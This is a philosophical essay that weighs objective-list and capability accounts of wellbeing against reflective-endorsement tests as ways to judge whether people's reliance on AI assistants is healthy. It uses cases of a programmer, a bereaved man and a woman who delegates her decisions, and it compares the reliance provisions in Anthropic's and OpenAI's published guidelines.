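# Objective-list and capability accounts of wellbeing against reflective endorsement as tests of reliance on AI assistants

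## Reliance on an assistant and two ways to judge it

People rely on an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, when they habitually leave to it something they would otherwise do or decide themselves, or seek from other people. Someone who no longer reads foreign letters without the assistant relies on it, but someone who asks for a single translation does not. Most such habits look harmless, and many save people a lot of tedious work. But some seem to make users lose a skill, a friendship or control of their own affairs, and the people who design assistants have to decide which habits an assistant should go along with.

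One way to judge reliance on an assistant is by the user's own view of it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its assistant Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Such a rule is an endorsement test, which counts reliance as acceptable if and only if the person endorses it or would do so on reflection.

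The other way is to ask how reliance affects the user's life. Objective-list theories of wellbeing hold that friendship, skill and running one's own life are good for people whether or not they care about them, so a habit that erodes these goods harms even a contented user. The related capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what people have a real opportunity to do and to be.

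The two ways of judging reliance agree about most users. If a man has lost his friends by relying on a chatbot and hates that this has happened, his reliance fails the endorsement test, and he has also lost friendship, which is on almost any list of goods. The two tests disagree about people who have lost such a good and do not mind.

### Reliance for tasks, for decisions and for emotional support

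In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is an attitude. They point out that someone short of time may rely on a system without trusting it much. Reliance is a neutral term here, and Ibrahim and colleagues use two others for the blameworthy cases. Overreliance is a failure on a particular occasion, when someone accepts a wrong output or hands over a job they should have kept. Overdependence is a longer pattern in which the system replaces a person's own judgment and learning. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), a study of a questionnaire for measuring such habits, defines dependence as beginning when the tool becomes a necessary support for things the person could once do alone.

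*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of things that go wrong between people and AI agents, describes users who come to depend on an agent "for emotional support, judgment, or tasks they previously managed themselves". These are three kinds of reliance, and each raises a different difficulty in deciding when it has gone too far.

Reliance for tasks is the easiest kind to assess, because many tasks have a checkable result. If an assistant writes code with a security hole and the programmer ships it, the programmer relied too much. But the programmer may steadily forget how to write code even if the assistant's code is right every time, and counting accepted errors would not detect this.

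Reliance for decisions has no such standard. Whether to leave a job or a partner depends on the person's values and on changing circumstances, so nobody can mark the assistant's answer right or wrong. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, therefore studied the form of people's requests. They distinguished requests for the assistant to make a judgment from requests for help in making one. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" treats the assistant as a decision-maker, whereas one who asks for ways of identifying fitness goals keeps the choice. A user who has the assistant write a personal message from scratch uses it as a ghost-writer, while one who pastes in a draft uses it as an editor. Fifty-two Americans gave the researchers their chat histories, about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Decision-maker was the most common of the scheme's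 eight roles. Among personal questions, the odds that a given donor's message asked for a verdict, an interpretation or a script rose by about 40% a year. The researchers had selected regular users who brought personal matters to an assistant, so the figures describe only people who already had that habit.

When someone asks an AI for emotional support, an observer can learn little even from the form of the request. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and they do not regard it as a problem in itself. They cite US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults used them for companionship. They decline to say how much comfort from a machine is too much, as a limit based on intensity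 would require, and instead look for reliance that has become compulsive, shuts other people out, or reduces the person's autonomy. In 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2%, and visible harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5%. The harm figure may well be low, because a transcript includes only what the user happens to mention, but the gap between the two figures is too wide for the behaviour to be treated as proof of harm.

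Researchers can often describe how someone relies on an assistant without being able to say whether the reliance is bad for that person. To say that, they need a view of what is good for a person.

### Three theories of what is good for a person

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A theory of wellbeing therefore leaves out other people's interests. An employer may want staff who can program without help, for example, and a country may want citizens who can argue without prompting. Philosophers also exclude things that are good only as a means. *The Elements of Well-Being*, an essay defending a list of goods, gives money, medicine and sleep as examples. This second exclusion matters for reliance because a skill might be valuable only for what it produces, in which case someone who uses a machine to produce the same thing is no worse off.

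The usual classification of theories comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the book *Reasons and Persons*:

- On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make their life happiest.
- On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life.
- On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones.

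Parfit's sample of goods included knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things included being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity. Parfit offered this sample only as an illustration, and it leaves out friendship, which *The Elements of Well-Being* lists alongside pleasure, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy.

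Plant (2025) notes in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the classification is still standard forty years later. Some philosophers want to add a fourth theory, on which wellbeing is a person's overall satisfaction with their life. Plant argues that this is a desire theory, because it too makes a person's wellbeing depend on their own judgment. If Plant is right, a user's report of being satisfied with a life arranged around an assistant is strong evidence of wellbeing on a desire theory, but much weaker evidence on an objective-list theory.

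The theories may agree about which things are good and still disagree about why. In Parfit's example, a desire theorist can hold that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while a list theorist holds that people do not want it because it is bad for them. This difference matters in practice only when someone stops objecting to deception.

Desire theories also need not count every desire. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. The drug gives no pleasure, but you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you then satisfy. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, the injection would have benefited you greatly. Parfit found this implausible and preferred a version that counts only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about substantial parts of them. On that version,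 what counts is your preference not to become an addict. A desire theorist of this sort can therefore object to an assistant that users open forty times a day if they would rather not live like that, but cannot easily object if they have considered their lives as a whole and are glad of the assistant.

### What is good for someone and what an assistant should do

None of these theories is enough to determine how an assistant should behave. Even if losing his friends was bad for a man, concluding that the assistant should urge him to ring them requires the further premises that it knows enough about him, that urging would work, and that the matter is any of its business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry makes the general point that a theory of wellbeing "in itself has no direct moral implications". Someone could hold a demanding and even élitist view of the good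 life and also forbid all paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice, or the replacement of their judgment, for their own good and without their consent. A family doctor may be certain that a patient's solitary retirement is bad for the patient and still think it improper to do more than ask about it.

A desire theory can also be less permissive than it sounds. A desire theorist who counts preferences about whole lives has a reason to refuse an addict the morning dose, even when the addict is asking for it.

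Debates about reliance often confuse what makes reliance good for a person with what test should be used to judge it. This confusion matters most for the endorsement test, because people can support it for quite different reasons. One supporter thinks that a person's considered approval is what makes reliance good for them. Another believes in a list of goods, but thinks that an assistant which knows its users only through chat should not overrule them. Suppose a critic describes someone who approves, on full reflection, of reliance that led them to lose every friend they had. The first supporter can deny that this is a counterexample, since on their view nothing bad has happened. The second can admit that the outcome is bad but still defend the test as a rule that does better overall than the alternatives. A critic who does not know which view a supporter holds will probably argue against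 the wrong one.

In moral philosophy, Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew a related distinction between an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for making decisions. Critics had rejected act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, because people run into trouble when they try to apply it. Bales replied that trouble with the procedure does not refute the account. By the same reasoning, a developer could hold that the right response is the one that most benefits the user, and still have the assistant choose responses by guessing what the user would approve of, on the grounds that such guesses go wrong less often than guesses about benefit.

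A theory of wellbeing can affect how we think people should be treated. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces the career of the philosopher Richard Arneson, who moved from a desire theory to an objective list. Arneson insisted that whether people have authority over their own lives is a separate question from whether their choices improve those lives. But if people can be mistaken about their own good, deferring to their view of it needs some other justification, and Arneson came to accept that even coercive paternalism is defensible in principle, though it should be used sparingly in practice. List theorists can consistently want assistants to leave people alone, but they need a reason for this beyond the objective list itself.

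### Three cases

The following cases test every view in later chapters. In each case, the assistant works well, nobody deceives the user, and the user approves of the arrangement, so no judgment about the reliance can rest on a faulty product or an unwilling user.

A programmer leaves all coding to an assistant, describing what each program must do and checking that it does it. The programs work, but the programmer is losing the ability to write one unaided and is content to accept that. The good at risk is competence, and how much of it is at risk depends partly on what sort of skill coding is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, compares some lost skills to navigation by the stars, which few people miss now that they have GPS. In its framework, losing a skill disempowers someone only if the skill was integral to seeing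 the world accurately or to judging and acting by their own values. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar allowance for mental arithmetic, a narrow skill for which calculators are a reliable substitute, but they worry that language models weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together. Coding might be a similarly narrow skill, or it might be where the programmer did most of their hard thinking.

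A bereaved man talks to an assistant every evening. He has let his friendships lapse and approves of this, since the assistant is patient and available at any hour, and the conversations comfort him. He stands to lose his relationships. This pattern is common in the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* collects. Of 54 involving unhealthy dependency, 49 concerned matters that users confided or asked advice about, and in those cases the reliance usually grew as it displaced people they might otherwise have turned to. His comfort also counts, since lists of goods generally include pleasure as well as friendship. He approves now, while grieving, but the case leaves open whether he would still approve with a clearer head.

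A woman lets an assistant choose her jobs, her purchases and her replies to her partner. Unlike the bereaved man, she has reflected on the arrangement and approves of it. Sharma and colleagues describe real users who asked for romantic messages word for word, in conversations of fifty to a hundred exchanges or more, and who seem to have sent them with little or no change. The good at risk in her case is practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and to plan one's life by it. This is easily confused with getting what one values. *The Elements of Well-Being* counts a life as autonomous to the extent that the person has important options, that her choices reflect her value judgments, and that she has given those judgments at least some thought. An assistant with enough information about the woman might pick the same job she would have picked. Her life would then closely match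 her values, although she had done almost none of the choosing.

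## Reflective endorsement and its versions

Whether the woman's reliance passes an endorsement test depends on whose approval counts, and when. She approves today, but in ten years she may wish she had made her own decisions. Someone who knew exactly how those decisions would have turned out might also have advised her to make them herself. The assistant that picks her next job can only guess at these last two judgments. Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices about which judgment matters.

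### The wording in the two developers' documents

Anthropic released its constitution on 22 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company's announcement of the release, calls the document a crucial part of training, so its wording has some effect on what Claude does. In the document's brief passage on reliance, as it stood in May 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want Claude to avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest". They then give the endorsement test, with the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want to learn how to write it. They write that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is against the person's interest. Their example of the second case is a person who relies on Claude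 for emotional support, which Claude can give while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

The exception for people who want to improve changes little, because a student who has asked to learn programming would presumably not endorse having Claude write every exercise. The exception for dependence against a person's interest is harder to interpret. If a person's interest is whatever they would endorse on reflection, the rule is still an endorsement test, and the exception only lets Claude infer an answer the person has not given. If their interest is something else, Claude may judge reliance bad for someone who would endorse it, and approval then matters for only some kinds of reliance. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, points out that a theory of wellbeing with this mixed structure is objective if a subjective theory has to make a person's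 favourable attitude necessary for anything to be good for them, but subjective if it need only make their good depend on their mind. The coding example does not settle which reading is right, because it concerns what someone wants to learn now, and people want plenty of things now that they would not endorse on reflection.

OpenAI published its revised Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the revised spec is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close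 to an item on an objective list of goods.

The part of the Spec closest to an endorsement test covers requests in general, including those that build up reliance. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants the model, which it now calls GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, GPT can tell a user that they might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI does not want GPT to guess where such reflection would lead and then act as though the user had already decided. In OpenAI's view, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is replacing that person's judgment with its own.

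Anthropic therefore uses endorsement on reflection as the standard for acceptable reliance, while OpenAI treats a likely lack of endorsement as a reason for the model to speak up. Suppose both assistants suspect the woman would, on reflection, want to choose her own jobs. GPT should raise the matter, then choose for her if she still wants it to. By Anthropic's standard her reliance is unacceptable, and Claude should at least not encourage it. It is less clear whether Claude should also decline to choose, because Askell and Carlsmith want it to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life.

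Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The complaint applies to the angry email. Most people who send one regret it within the day, and the sender's later, better-informed and calmer present selves would all give the same advice. Reliance that has lasted for years is a harder case because those selves may disagree. Neither the constitution nor the Spec is a reliable guide to what the assistants actually do. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

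### Four tests

The phrase "would endorse on reflection" covers at least four tests:

- Present endorsement: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if P approves of R now.
- Retrospective endorsement: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if P would approve of R when looking back on it later.
- Idealised endorsement: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if a version of P who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error would approve of P's relying in this way.
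- Predicted endorsement: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if the assistant, going by what it knows about P, expects that this better-informed version of P would approve.

Present endorsement is the only version that an assistant can check by asking the user. All three cases pass, because all three users approve of what they are doing. Its weakness is that people can approve of something they know little about. The programmer knows they are losing some skill, but may not know how much they have lost or how long it would take to regain.

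Retrospective endorsement allows for this, since by then the person has lived with the results. The bereaved man might say two years later that he wishes he had answered his friends' messages, or that the evening conversations got him through the worst of it. But someone has to decide which later date counts, as he might say one thing after two years and the other after ten. A deeper problem is that what people approve of later can depend on what they chose. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines that you are considering marriage and know that you would prefer to be unmarried if you married, and married if you did not. You will disapprove of either choice afterwards. Bykvist argues more generally that incoherence threatens any theory on which preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Reliance could easily produce the opposite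 pattern. The programmer may come to care about other parts of the job if they stop writing code, or to value the craft if they continue, and be glad of whichever they chose. Both choices would then pass the test, so it gives the programmer no basis for choosing between them.

Idealised endorsement doesn't require picking a date, and it removes the problem of ignorance, but nobody can question the better-informed self. The woman is perhaps the closest of the three users to her ideal self, since she has already reflected on her arrangement and would differ from that self mainly in what she knows. The grieving man is further from his.

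An assistant can apply the idealised test only by predicting its result, so a developer who adopts idealised endorsement as a standard will in practice get predicted endorsement. The two can differ substantially even when the assistant predicts well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people rely on an assistant in some way and 950 of them would endorse this with full information. The assistant correctly identifies 80% of the 50 who would not, but wrongly expects 10% of the 950 to disapprove. If it warns everyone it expects to disapprove, it will warn 40 people who would and 95 who would not, so about 70% of its warnings will be mistaken. In general, if *d* is the share of users who would disapprove, *h* the share of those whom the assistant correctly identifies, and *f* the share of approving users whom it misjudges, most of its warnings are mistaken whenever *f*(1 − *d*) is greater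 than *hd*.

This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that a prediction is not a decision. An assistant that mentions a concern to 95 people who do not share it takes a few seconds of each person's time, but one that acts on the concern without asking overrules all of them based on a view they would never have held.

### Frankfurt, Railton and Sumner

Most of the philosophers behind these tests were not writing about technology, and Harry Frankfurt, one of the most influential, was not writing about wellbeing either. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A man may want to open a chatbot and also wish he didn't want to. Frankfurt was most interested in which desire a person wants to act on. In his best-known example, two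 addicts crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, and feels overpowered when he acts on the craving instead. The willing addict is happy to be moved by the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

Frankfurt used the distinction to explain free will and what it is to be a person. Applied to reliance, it suggests a more demanding kind of present endorsement, in which users must approve of the desires that keep bringing them back. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening and despises the habit would fail this test, but the bereaved man would pass, because he is more like the willing addict. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raises a more basic doubt. Watson argued that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and that being about another desire does not explain why it should count as what the person really wants. This doubt is serious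 here because an assistant that can affect what people want might also affect what they want to want.

Peter Railton argued that the missing authority comes from full information. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who is miserable in a foreign country and craves milk, a familiar comfort. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and has unlimited powers of imagination and reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

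In Railton's account, Lonnie-Plus is an adviser who considers what to want for someone with Lonnie's limited knowledge and in Lonnie's situation, not what he would want for himself. Lonnie may badly need a phrasebook, even though Lonnie-Plus, who already knows everything, has no use for one. Without this distinction, idealised endorsement would absurdly imply that no programmer should use a coding assistant, because a programmer who knew everything would never need one. Railton also thinks that ordinary facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, explain why Lonnie-Plus would give his advice, so Lonnie-Plus is a way of picking out the facts that matter.

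L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) gives the actual person a larger role. Sumner holds that wellbeing is authentic happiness. People are happy, in his sense, when they are satisfied with how their lives are going, and their happiness is authentic when this satisfaction is informed and autonomous. For example, a woman might be happy for years with a partner who is secretly unfaithful, so that her happiness rests on a false belief. How much this detracts from her wellbeing depends on her, because Sumner thinks missing information matters only if having it would have changed how she felt about her life.

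On Railton's theory, something can be good for people who never come to approve of it, as long as their informed selves would recommend it. Sumner starts with the satisfaction people actually have, then looks for anything that discredits it. A test based on Sumner's view would count a person's reliance as acceptable if and only if the person approves of it, would still approve after learning the facts, and judges by standards they came to hold autonomously. The bereaved man might well meet the condition about facts. He knows that his friendships have lapsed, and if he learned that his old friends missed him, he might be sorry but still prefer his evenings as they are. The condition about autonomy is harder to assess when the assistant has helped form his standards.

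### Why people find endorsement attractive

Much of the appeal of an endorsement test is that it respects the people it is about. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) placed as many of its rules as possible at the level users can most easily override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". The same attitude underlies desire theories of wellbeing. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind these theories is that we should evaluate a person's life by that person's own criteria, using goals that are not completely alien to theirs. This intuition is weaker than the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless they endorse it. Someone could share the intuition and still think that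 a friendship does some good for someone who does not endorse it.

An endorsement test also adjusts to the person. A retired teacher who maintains a choir's website and a trainee at a software company may both leave all their coding to an assistant. The teacher would probably endorse this after any amount of reflection, but the trainee might not. A developer using a fixed rule about coding would have to foresee both cases, along with those of millions of other users. With an endorsement test, no one has to specify the answer for each person in advance.

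The test also seems to let developers avoid deciding what a good life is. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to impose its own notion of what is good for different individuals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for having models follow instructions instead of pursuing the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. That argument is about society, but it has some force for individual lives too, since it would be strange for a software company to decide how many friends a widower should have.

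These considerations do not support all four tests equally. Respect is a strong reason for present endorsement, because the developer is deferring to something the person has actually said, but a much weaker reason for idealised endorsement. A developer who tells the woman that a wiser version of herself disapproves of her arrangement is disagreeing with her rather than deferring to her. Adding information makes her approval a better guide to what is good for her, but also less recognisably her own.

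The neutrality is also only partial. Someone has to decide which facts the informed self should know and what counts as reasoning clearly, and a developer who thinks friendship is important will probably include more facts about it. Still, the woman can dispute a fact more easily than a company's ranking of goods, so endorsement leaves more of the judgment to her.

### Objections to the better-informed self

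Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that rational desires are those that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected to the idea of being fully informed, because the same facts can be represented in many ways and people may respond differently to each. A person can learn about an illness from statistics, photographs or a patient's diary. All of these may be accurate, and there is no uniquely vivid version that would show what the person "really" wants once informed.

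A defender of Railton can accept some indeterminacy and count only verdicts that hold under every accurate description. If the informed self would approve under some accurate descriptions and disapprove under others, perhaps neither choice is better for the person. That seems a reasonable reply for a theory of wellbeing, but it does not help an assistant much, because an assistant has to use particular words. The woman might approve of her arrangement if the assistant described it as having an excellent adviser on call, and disapprove if it told her she had not made a major decision in three years, though both descriptions could be true. When OpenAI tells GPT to help users reflect, it also gives GPT some influence over what they conclude.

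Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, accepts that actual preferences can be misinformed but argues that appealing to fully informed ones is unworkable. To rank whole lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and a written report would not be enough. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Life in a closed religious community feels different to a person who has never considered leaving than to one who has already tried life in a city. If the informed self lives through every life in turn, the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. It could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then it would have to combine the outlooks of thousands of people who valued different things. There is little reason to expect this to produce a single stable ranking.

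Questions about reliance usually require a much smaller comparison. The programmer only needs to compare a life with the assistant to one with less of it, rather than every possible life, and has already experienced something like both. So have the bereaved man, who had friends before he had the assistant, and the woman, who used to make her own decisions. Their memories are imperfect, but they are better placed to judge than Sobel's informed self. The reply is less convincing for a teenager who has asked an assistant what to do since the age of eight. That teenager would have to become a rather different person to know what it is like to decide for oneself.

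Sobel also worries about how the informed self would regard the actual one. We might feel that we would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and a being with perfect knowledge might feel the same way about living as one of us, which would make its advice useless. Railton's adviser avoids part of the problem because it considers what to want if it were in the actual person's position, with that person's abilities. But the adviser must also care about the person in the right way. If we say that it wants whatever is good for the person, we are using the idea the theory was meant to explain.

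Connie Rosati asks why we should listen to such an adviser at all. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), summarises the view Rosati criticises as the claim that your good is what you would want for yourself if you fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, your situation and the various ways your life might go. Rosati argues that your good has to connect with what you care about, but that taking in so much information could change what you care about. To appreciate a life of ruthless ambition, you might have to become more ruthless, and the person you became might give advice that you had no reason to follow.

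Rosati also argues, as Beaulieu (1997) explains, that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. The woman might admire decisive people and hope to become one, although nearly all her everyday wants incline her to let the assistant choose. An informed adviser who began from those wants would miss something important about her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by counting personal ideals among a person's motives, so that the adviser starts from them too. This seems right but incomplete. It suggests that an assistant trying to predict endorsement should consider what users say they admire as well as what they ask for, but it does not help with a user who has no such ideal. If the programmer never cared about craftsmanship, the adviser may have no reason to recommend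 it, and a defender of idealised endorsement will have to say that nothing is wrong.

Even if a fully informed self were possible, we would still need to explain why its approval should count for more than the actual person's. David Enoch (2005) notes in *Why Idealize?* that we normally prefer good conditions for judgment because they help us get something right. We look at paint in daylight, for example, to see what colour it is. If informed approval matters for this sort of reason, it is only evidence of what is already good for the person. But defenders of idealised endorsement hold that approval makes things good for people, and on that view it is less obvious why ignorance should disqualify a person's approval.

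One answer is that people who approve of an arrangement because they have a false picture of it are approving of something else. On this view, users need information so that they approve of the reliance as it actually is, and the information need not reveal any independent good. This works well for plain errors of fact, such as a user's belief that a person is writing the assistant's replies, but less well for Lonnie-Plus's unlimited imagination, which goes far beyond correcting mistakes. A developer who uses endorsement only as a rule of thumb can easily accept Enoch's point and say that informed users are better at recognising what is good for them. But that assumes there is something for them to recognise, and the developer needs some idea of what it is.

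## Objective lists, and whether a good can benefit someone who rejects it

Objective-list theorists hold that friendship is good for people whether or not they approve of it, so an informed user who approves of it is recognising something that was already true. A developer who accepted this could count the bereaved man's lapsed friendships as a loss without guessing what he would say about them on reflection. But the developer would also have to accept that something can benefit a person who wants nothing to do with it, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

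### What list theorists claim

Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, describes the theory as pluralistic and objective. It is pluralistic because it names several basic goods but no underlying property they share, and objective because those goods benefit people regardless of their attitudes. Only objectivity is essential, since a list could have a single entry, as Fletcher points out in *Objective List Theories*. A theory of wellbeing is therefore an objective-list theory if and only if it names one or more things as good for people in themselves and denies that a person must favour a thing, now or on reflection, for it to be good for them.

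Hedonism meets this definition. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say that it was good for him, even though he did not want it.

Fletcher also distinguishes two claims. The first is that nothing is good for someone unless they have a favourable attitude towards it, which list theorists must deny. The second is that whether someone has a particular good can depend on their attitudes, which list theorists can accept. For example, friendship consists partly of affection, so a man who feels nothing for anybody has no friends. But a list theorist will say that a man who does have friends benefits from them even if he believes friendship is a waste of time.

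A list does not explain why its entries are good. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats "which things?" and "why those?" as separate questions. Fletcher compares this to the difference between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and divine-command theory, which explains what makes actions wrong. Some list theorists do offer an explanation. Perfectionists, for example, hold that knowledge and similar goods benefit people by perfecting human nature. Others offer only the list. A developer could likewise train an assistant to protect friendship without having a theory of what makes friendship good, but would then have little to say to a user who asks why friendship should matter to them.

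### Four lists compared

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Thomas Hurka's list in *The Best Things in Life* (2011) is pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue, and love and friendship. Fletcher proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. The table shows which of the goods at risk in the three cases appear on each of these lists and on Parfit's sample list.

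| | Competence or achievement | Relationships | Autonomy | Practical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Partly, under play | Friendship | Within practical reasonableness | Practical reasonableness |
| Parfit | Development of one's abilities | Having children and being a good parent | Loss of liberty is among the bad things | Partly, under rational activity |
| Hurka | Achievement | Love and friendship | No separate entry | No separate entry |
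| Fletcher | Achievement | Friendship | Not tested | No entry |

All four lists include relationships of some kind, but only Finnis's has a separate entry for practical reason. Nussbaum's list of capabilities has one too. A developer who relied on what list theorists agree about would therefore have more reason to worry about the bereaved man than about the woman who lets an assistant choose her jobs.

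### Competence

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker tests whether something belongs on a list by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life seems better for the person living it, Hooker checks whether something else, such as extra pleasure, could explain why. Significant achievement seems to Hooker to pass this test. People often give up pleasure and neglect their friends to achieve something, and some never find out that they succeeded, so the benefit cannot always come from enjoying the success. Hooker agrees with Hurka that long and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones.

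Suppose two programmers produce the same software and have the same income, friends and pleasures, but only one could write the code unaided. That programmer's life may seem slightly better, but perhaps only because the skill would be useful if the assistant broke down or an employer stopped allowing it, not because the skill is good in itself. If we stipulate that the assistant will never fail and nobody will ever need the skill, most of the difference seems to disappear, since an ability that someone never uses adds very little to their life.

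Using a skill may matter more than merely having it, even when nobody needs the result. A phone can beat any human at chess, yet people still devote years to the game. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that the difficulty of a game can make it worth playing even though its goal is trivial. This is probably the best argument that competence is good in itself, and it applies to coding as well as to chess. The programmer has given up years of doing something difficult well, which is a greater loss than losing the dormant ability.

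Whether the programmer is worse off overall depends on what replaces the coding. Someone who now designs more ambitious systems may be achieving more than before, while someone who spends the day approving the assistant's output is probably achieving less. Hooker also thinks each further instance of a good adds less than the last, so the loss is greater if coding was the programmer's only real accomplishment. The programmer may also lose knowledge, since people who stop writing programs may stop understanding how they work.

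So losing a skill nobody needs is a loss when the person would otherwise have kept using it for something difficult and now does nothing comparable. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that failed projects and unhealthy relationships do not directly detract from wellbeing, although they can prevent people from obtaining goods. A lost skill can likewise leave a person with less achievement without being a harm in itself.

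### Relationships

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument against the view that friendship is good only because it is pleasant. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. A man connected to it could enjoy the company of devoted friends who did not exist. Many people think he would be missing something, and if they are right, friendship has value beyond the pleasure it brings.

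The bereaved man is not deceived in this way, because he knows he is talking to an assistant. But the man in the machine also lacks people who know and care about him, and he would still lack them if he were not deceived. If an assistant cannot care about the bereaved man as a friend would, his evenings with it do not replace what he has given up, however much they comfort him.

Hooker argues that friendship is a separate good, not just another kind of achievement. Hooker grants that keeping a friend can be an impressive achievement, and imagines Frieda, who has stood by the moody and self-destructive Markus for decades. But a person with many achievements and no friends would benefit hugely from making one. If friendship were merely another achievement, it would add only a little to a life already full of them. By the same reasoning, the bereaved man's success at work would not make up for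 his having no friends, and losing his last friend would harm him far more than losing one of twenty.

Hooker's further test is whether we feel sympathy for someone who lacks a supposed good and has nothing to make up for it. Most of us would feel sorry for the bereaved man anyway, because someone he loved has died. A better test case is a man who has lost nobody but has drifted from his friends to an assistant. I suspect many people would still feel sorry for him, though less sorry and less sure why.

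His comfort must also count as a benefit. Hooker thinks even a drink savoured each night before bed adds a little to a person's wellbeing, and an hour of relief from grief is surely worth more than that. Fletcher's list has no weights, so we cannot use it to decide whether the comfort makes up for the friendships.

### Autonomy and practical reason

Hooker also applies the two-lives test to autonomy. People who decide for themselves make mistakes as well as good choices, so we can imagine a more and a less autonomous life with equal amounts of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. The more autonomous life seems better to Hooker. Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) gives a reason for this intuition, which readers who think that decisions matter only for their results may not share. Someone who picks one of ten good options is responsible for taking it and for turning down the other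 nine. If she had only one option, she would be responsible for less of what happened.

By this standard, the woman loses something when the assistant compares the ten jobs and shows her only one. But she keeps a fair amount of autonomy by Hooker's definition, because she has reflected on the arrangement, it may serve her values well, and she can end it at any time. People who let a financial adviser manage their savings do something similar, and few of us think they have stopped running their own lives.

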